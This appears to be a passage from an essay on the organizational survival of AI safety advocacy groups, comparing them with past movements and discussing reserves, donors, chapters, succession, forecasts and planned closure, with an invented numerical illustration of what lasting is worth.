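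Another difference is that much of the expertise and money is inside the companies that campaigners want to restrain. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said in a survey of AI safety experts that if people worried about the climate had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong. Harrison notes that opponents of GM crops had no friends at Monsanto to offend. AI campaigners' friends in the laboratories can warn the public, but they may also urge the laboratories' critics to show restraint. The nearest precedent is the atomic scientists, who had built the bomb themselves but had no ownership stake in it.

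AI safety groups may have no single event that marks success or failure. SANE's supporters could see that the test ban treaty had passed. Leicht observes that road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design without losing track of their goal, but that nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. A company that stops releasing its most powerful models might appear to have conceded, but it could keep using them internally with less outside scrutiny. The lack of a clear victory may spare AI safety groups the sudden loss of income that SANE suffered. It is also hard for them to tell donors what their money achieved, or to know when to stop, without one.

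### What survival is worth: an illustration

An organization that expects to have little time must decide how much of its current strength to give up in order to last. The following numbers are invented to illustrate what the answer depends on.

Suppose that one decisive chance to act will come, perhaps a crisis that makes Congress willing to pass a strong law. Suppose also that the chance comes at a constant rate of *h* a year and that an AI safety organization closes, independently, at a constant rate of *d* a year. The probability that the organization is still open when the chance comes is *h*/(*h* + *d*), because each event's probability of happening first is proportional to its rate.

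Suppose *h* is 0.2, which means an average wait of five years for the decisive moment. If *d* is 0.3, the organization has a 40 per cent chance of being open when that moment comes. Cutting *d* to 0.1 raises the chance to 67 per cent. If the organization's influence at that moment is proportional to its campaigning strength, it could give up to 40 per cent of that strength in exchange for the lower *d* and be no worse off, because 60 per cent of 67 is 40.

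| Average wait | Chance of being open, *d* = 0.3 | Chance of being open, *d* = 0.1 | Most strength worth giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (*h* = 1) | 77% | 91% | 15% |
| 5 years (*h* = 0.2) | 40% | 67% | 40% |
| 20 years (*h* = 0.05) | 14% | 33% | 57% |

Short timelines therefore reduce the value of building an organization that lasts, but don't eliminate it. The value falls further if a catastrophe might come before the chance to act. In the five-year case, adding a risk of catastrophe at a rate of 0.2 a year lowers the break-even loss from 40 to 29 per cent.

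The value of spending on survival also depends on how secure an organization already is. The North Carolina environmental groups that Kim studied closed at only about 3 per cent a year. At that rate, an organization has an 87 per cent chance of still being open after a five-year wait, so even guaranteed survival would justify giving up at most 13 per cent of its strength. The case for spending on survival is strongest for fragile groups such as PauseAI, whose leaders wrote in June 2026 that they wanted never again to be "one grant away from closing".

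None of the example's assumptions holds for real organizations. The risk of closure jumps when a large grant ends. The two events are not independent, since a crash in AI shares could ruin donors and make politicians more willing to regulate in the same month. A campaign can also create its own opportunity, as the freeze activists did with local referendums, so weakening it may delay that opportunity.

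An organization that survives until a crisis may still lack the means to use it. The Federation of American Scientists was still operating in 1969 but had too little money to do much with a crisis. Da Rui and Fournes argue that organizations must already have the capacity to use an opportunity when it comes, and PauseAI has tried out a rapid-response system once, when Anthropic released its Mythos model. Work can also continue after an organization closes. Oregon's freeze activists helped win a halt to nuclear testing five years after the national campaign closed.

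### Money

Without reserves, 350.org had to cut its staff after two years of deficits, while savings let the Machine Intelligence Research Institute change course. But Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute even though the institute had plenty of money.

An organization that saves a tenth of its income for five years builds a reserve that covers a little over six months of spending. That seems worthwhile for a group that expects to have five years before a crisis. A group that expects a crisis next year cannot build a reserve in time, and would do better to ask a donor to pay for two years in advance.

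Varied funding is harder to get than it sounds, because one event can make several donors cut back at once. The environmental law groups had varied funding by the time the Ford Foundation cut back, but the collapse of FTX in 2022 made AI safety's other large donor hold back too. Organizations can check for this risk by asking what single event, such as a fall in AI shares, would make two of their donors stop giving.

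Relying on one donor can make sense for a short campaign. Health Care for America Now got more than half its money from a single foundation and helped win the law it sought within two years. Finding many small donors takes staff time, and people who give by post or online tend to donate when they are alarmed and later stop, as Greenpeace discovered.

### Members, rules and leaders

The best argument for chapters is that some nuclear freeze chapters outlasted their national office. But the Emergency Peace Campaign's tiny chapters all closed when it did. To last, a chapter needs members who know each other and some work of its own.

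Advertising reaches people much faster than chapters do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI's own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views since the start of 2025, while one video it paid an established creator to make drew 1.6 million. But those viewers follow the creator, and ControlAI would have to pay again to reach them. A national office with chapters also gives up some control over its name, as PauseAI's break with PauseAI US showed. Chapters make sense for groups that need voters, but METR, which tests AI systems, has no obvious use for them.

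Rules for settling disagreements would have helped the American Anti-Slavery Society, which let whichever side brought more people to a church meeting in 1840 decide its future. The Sierra Club split in 1969 despite holding a postal ballot, but the ballot left it with its property and staff. Rules work only if people accept the result, as OpenAI's directors found when they dismissed Altman in 2023. PauseAI's chapters cannot vote to overrule its global office. Giving them that power would slow decisions, and Staggenborg's study of Chicago feminists suggests that formal organizations also try fewer new things. A group of six friends probably needs only a page of rules.

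AI safety organizations also need rules for conduct. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted with its director of public engagement little more than two weeks into his job, after recordings surfaced of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. He said he regretted the words. A volunteer network with an open chat server often can't act as quickly as an employer, and may not know who its members are.

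Humans in Control changed directors without a fight, which is the best recent case for planning a succession. PauseAI's German chapter plans for succession locally, so that groups keep going when their leaders have to leave. But Jeremy Stone revived the Federation of American Scientists almost alone, and Alice Paul held the National Woman's Party together for decades by running it autocratically, so a capable founder may be worth keeping. Even then, an organization can't rely on its founder staying healthy or sensible. Training a deputy takes time from the people who have least of it, and the deputy may feel less urgency.

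### Dates, laws and endings

The Millerites gained recruits by predicting a specific date and lost many of them when it passed, but Zero Population Growth survived the failure of Ehrlich's famine forecasts because it had other work to do. A warning with no date will not persuade a careful listener, because no event could contradict it. Forecasts stated as probabilities avoid both problems. The 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, estimated only a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, so their failure to do so by then would not refute the estimate.

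Fundraising makes this discipline difficult. Da Rui and Fournes call their work "likely decisive to humanity's survival past the next few years", which critics could quote against them in 2031. In the same appeal, they estimate that with ten times the money they would have a more than 80 per cent chance of building a large and effective movement in under two years. This dated claim is much better because it concerns something they control and a donor could check it.

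Legal roles last longest when a statute creates them, which makes Britain's Climate Change Committee more secure than the British or American AI institute. Even statutory roles can be weakened, as the Environmental Protection Agency's retreat from regulating greenhouse gases showed. Winning a statute also takes years and allies. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a fairly modest AI safety bill that would have required outside audits. Campaigners who succeed may then spend their time on whatever the law covers. Small volunteer groups have reason to be wary of enforcing such laws themselves, since those in North Carolina that took part in lawsuits closed more often than those that did not.

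Some organizations should plan to close. The main suffrage association disbanded after winning the vote and was succeeded by the League of Women Voters, but the American Anti-Slavery Society had no successor when it closed in 1870. AI safety groups have no equivalent of the vote to mark the end of their work, so they would have to set some other test, such as whether another group now does the same work better. PauseAI's leaders say that in such a case they could hand over work or merge. If an organization publishes a closing date, good staff start looking for other jobs and donors lose interest. It can avoid much of that by agreeing privately who would get its supporter lists, research and remaining money, and by asking supporters beforehand for permission to pass their names on.
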